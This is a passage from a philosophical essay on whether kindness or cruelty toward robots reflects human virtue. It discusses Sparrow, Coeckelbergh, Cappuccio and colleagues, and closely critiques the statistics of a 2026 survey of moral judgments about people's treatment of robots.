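He also argues that vice requires knowledge just as virtue does. To be deliberately cruel, people must know what would cause harm and why it is wrong, and if they do harm without realising it, they are probably not vicious. Sparrow can accept much of this, because the bungling poisoner knows that poison kills and that murder is wrong, and is mistaken only about what is in the bottle. The dispute is then over whether an act can still be kind when the person is similarly mistaken, or even when they aren't mistaken at all. Someone who tends a stranger's neglected grave knows that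 the dead can't enjoy the flowers, and many people would still think well of them. Sparrow could say that this respect is for the person who died, but then he needs to explain why patting a robot dog can't express affection for dogs, and he says only that it is difficult to see how it could.

Coeckelbergh compares kindness to robots with training in a flight simulator. Pilots learn to fly in a simulator, and people may likewise learn to be kind by practising on a robot. This doesn't contradict Sparrow, who had already granted that someone might become kind in this way and denied only that the practice is itself kind.

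Still, the comparison raises a problem for Sparrow. A man who knows he is impatient might look after a robot pet for six months to learn gentleness before he gets a real dog. He knows what the robot is and has a sensible plan for treating the dog well, which looks like practical wisdom. It would be odd to see nothing admirable in this, even if we admire his concern for the future dog more than his kindness to the robot.

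Coeckelbergh also objects that Sparrow applies two standards. Virtue ethics was supposed to let us criticise robot abuse without settling what robots are, because we would judge only the abuser. But when Sparrow turns to kindness, he asks whether the robot can benefit, which depends on what the robot is. Sparrow could answer that he is still judging the human. He is willing to credit people who reasonably mistake a robot for an animal, so he faults the robot dog's owner for poor understanding, not for failing to benefit the robot.

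Coeckelbergh then asks who decides what the robot really is. White men once wrongly denied that women, non-white people and animals had the same needs as they did. That is a good reason to be cautious about confident denials, but it is not evidence that a present-day robot feels anything. If a robot did have feelings, people would have a reason to treat it well for its own sake and would no longer need an argument about character.

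### Robots that seem to recognise their owners

Virtue ethics also needs to explain why people should be considerate to robots and not to toasters. *Sympathy for Dolores* (Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald, 2019) bases its answer on social recognition theory, which holds that people form their sense of who they are partly through the way others recognise and respond to them. A social robot reacts to its owner much as another person might, and the owner responds socially despite knowing that it is a machine. Cappuccio and colleagues call such robots "pseudo-persons". A toaster doesn't seem to recognise anybody, so people don't form this kind of relationship with it.

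Cappuccio and colleagues worry especially about robots' obedience. A human servant can think badly of an unworthy master, but a robot that follows every order never challenges its owner. Anyone who can afford one becomes a master without needing wisdom or answering to anybody. The researchers fear that owners may come to enjoy this power, expect the same service from people and lose some of their empathy. They compare the possible effect on owners to that of keeping human slaves.

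Unlike Sparrow, they think that relationships with robots can cultivate virtues as well as vices. One objection is that a practically wise person would see that the robot is a machine and not bother to be considerate to it. They reply that people form moral habits largely without reflection, so knowing that the robot is a machine does little to stop the habits from forming. They also think that people who train themselves to feel nothing for robots might lose some of their empathy for other people.

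Sparrow's argument was attractive because it did not depend on evidence, but this one largely does. Cappuccio and colleagues claim that robot abuse both reveals bad traits and strengthens them. Whether it strengthens them is an empirical question, and they acknowledge that systematic long-term studies are lacking. Their fear about obedient machines also gets little support from Burton and Gaskin's research, which found no sign that ordering digital assistants about makes adults ruder.

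Cappuccio and colleagues don't think a general rule can determine which acts of robot abuse are vicious. They regard a collector who brutally rapes and tortures sex robots as almost certainly vicious, but would judge someone differently for doing the same in a supervised programme to overcome violent urges. They prefer to influence people through good examples, robot design and codes of conduct, and don't want to censor what adults do with their robots in private.

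### Forty stories about people and robots

Sparrow wrote that he regretted not having run an experiment on how many people share his intuitions, though audiences at his talks mostly seemed to. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote or adapted 40 short stories about people's behaviour towards robots and sorted them into ten levels, from least to most morally permissible. Each level had one story for each of the four classical virtues: prudence, justice, courage and temperance. In one of the least permissible stories, Paul yells at his robot assistant, knocks it down and kicks it out into the rain after it suggests a better work arrangement. In one of the most permissible, Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

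The researchers recruited 165 adults in the United States and analysed answers from 146, excluding 17 people with incomplete data and two others. They randomly assigned each person to one level, so each story had ratings from about 15 people. For each of their four stories, participants rated the person's character on 24 statements, using a scale from 1 to 10, and then rated how permissible the behaviour was. If Sparrow's intuition is common, people should condemn the worst characters more strongly than they praise the best.

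Wang and colleagues conclude that participants praised kind behaviour as much as they condemned cruel behaviour. The published scores average 3.09 for the worst level of behaviour and 7.92 for the best, each about 2.4 points from the midpoint of 5.5.

Two of the stories allow a closer comparison between unkindness and kindness to a robot. Grace trips a robot that is cleaning a hallway and laughs when it falls, while Emma shares her umbrella with a robot that has to deliver a document in the rain. Grace scored about 3.2 and Emma about 7.7, again almost equally far from the midpoint. These figures assume that the published table's row and column labels are swapped, as the pattern of scores suggests. With the labels as printed, the scores are 3.5 and 7.3, still nearly the same distance from the midpoint.

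The other levels are less balanced. The second-worst stories averaged 3.74 (1.8 points below the midpoint), while the second-best averaged 8.26 (2.8 points above it). If anything, participants were more generous than harsh, the reverse of Sparrow's pattern.

Wang and colleagues base their main argument on a cubic curve, which can bend twice and was the best fit when they plotted ratings of character against ratings of permissibility. They call the curve symmetrical, but a cubic curve is symmetrical about its own central point, which need not be the middle of the rating scale, so its shape doesn't show that praise and blame balance. A simpler comparison better supports their argument. Sparrow's view implies a line with one bend, steeper at the cruel end than at the kind end. Allowing one bend hardly improved on a straight line, raising the share of variation explained in ratings of courage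 from 48.9% to 49.2%.

The permissibility ratings are unreliable, however. Participants rated how permissible, how right and how praiseworthy the behaviour was, and these three ratings should have been correlated. Their Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of such agreement, was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Participants may have been confused, since they apparently had to answer questions beginning "How" on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Noise in the ratings makes the shape of any curve harder to determine. It affects the averages for each level less, although the researchers had used the same questions to sort the stories.

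The character questionnaire's 24 statements were meant to measure four virtues, but participants' answers to them were so alike that a statistical analysis found only one underlying factor. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants simply judged people as good or bad. Many of the statements are also about competence, such as whether someone sets challenging goals. This may be why Dr Grace, a scientist who treats patients and robots as disposable, apparently scored above 5 for both courage and temperance. Without her story, the average for the worst level falls to 2.63, which is 2.9 points below the midpoint, so the balance between the two extremes depends partly on her.

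Another difficulty is that many of the stories at the good end don't test Sparrow's claim. In one of the best, a robot cashier malfunctions and offers to pay Ben for his shopping, and he calls the manager and pays. In another, Eric spends decades researching robot repair and gives away his findings, making robots more accessible to everyone. Sparrow could praise both men because people benefit from what they do. The researchers also tested and replaced stories until they had some at every level of permissibility. If most kind acts towards robots struck people as neutral, this procedure would have replaced them with the few that people admired.

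Participants only read about these events, and they might have judged Paul more harshly if they had seen his robot squatting in the rain. Wang and colleagues point out that few researchers could afford to stage house fires and destroy expensive robots. But Sparrow's claim could be tested directly with four films, each shown to a different group, of a man patting a robot dog, patting a real dog, kicking a robot dog and kicking a real dog. If Sparrow is right about people's intuitions, both kicks should lower viewers' opinion of the man, but only patting the real dog should raise it.

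### What a survey can settle

If a better experiment gave the same result, it would refute Sparrow's impression that many people share his intuitions. But he also claims that the intuitions are correct, and the argument from practical wisdom doesn't depend on a majority sharing them. A man who reads bedtime stories to his fridge might be confused about what a fridge is, even if everyone in his town admired him for it.

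The result would still weaken Sparrow's position in two ways. He addresses his paper mainly to readers who share his intuitions, so if few people do, he has fewer readers to convince and less to explain. His argument also assumes that kindness aims at the welfare of creatures that can feel. This is partly a claim about what "kindness" means, and ordinary speakers have some authority over the word's meaning. If most of them say without hesitation that Emma was kind to the robot, the assumption needs more defence than he gives it.

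Praise for Emma would also bear on why people object to robot abuse. People who think that only the abuser's character matters have no particular reason to think that an umbrella benefits a robot. People who admire Emma for helping the robot may be treating it as able to benefit, which would support the welfare explanation. But they may simply think that a woman who notices a robot's difficulty would notice a person's, or be pleased that she saved the company's machine from water damage. Wang and colleagues didn't ask participants for their reasons.

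### Kicking without pleasure

Sparrow's argument is about people who enjoy being cruel to robots. Suppose a man kicks his robot dog aside every morning because it keeps stopping at the foot of the stairs. If he is sure it feels nothing and enjoys the kick no more than pushing a door shut with his foot, Sparrow's argument gives us no reason to call him cruel. Cappuccio and colleagues reach a similar verdict on a worker whose job is to dismantle old social robots or kick new ones to test their balance. They say nobody can blame the worker for refusing to empathise, because the worker has no social relationship with the robots and the job requires detachment.

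The man on the stairs isn't callous either, because callous people are indifferent to suffering and he is indifferent to a machine that doesn't suffer. By the standard Sparrow applies to kindness, he understands his situation correctly. Miyahara and Shimizu even count it as a skill to step back from the impression that a machine has a mind. Cappuccio and colleagues might worry that he is suppressing his compassion, but he may not feel any for the robot.

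A virtue ethicist can accept that the same kick is vicious in one person and innocent in another, but onlookers can't see the motive. Almost all the students who hammered the Microbug in Bartneck's experiment giggled or laughed, yet several of them protested, so laughter is poor evidence of enjoyment. Viewers of a short video have even less evidence of motive. Anyone who still minds the kick after learning that the kicker took no pleasure in it must object for some other reason.

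Kate Darling's refusal to smash a Pleo in front of an audience is harder for Sparrow to explain. She thought that smashing it would reflect on her character, although she knew that the toy felt nothing. She would presumably have hated the task, so doing it would not have shown that she enjoyed cruelty. It might have shown that she could ignore her own sympathy because a radio host asked her to. That is a different failing and perhaps a more common one, as Milgram's obedient volunteers suggest.

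To cover Darling's case, the character account would have to criticise people who override their sympathy for a trivial reason, as well as those who enjoy cruelty. But Darling believed her sympathy was misplaced. People who walk across the glass floor of a tall tower also override a strong feeling they believe is mistaken, often just for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them reckless.
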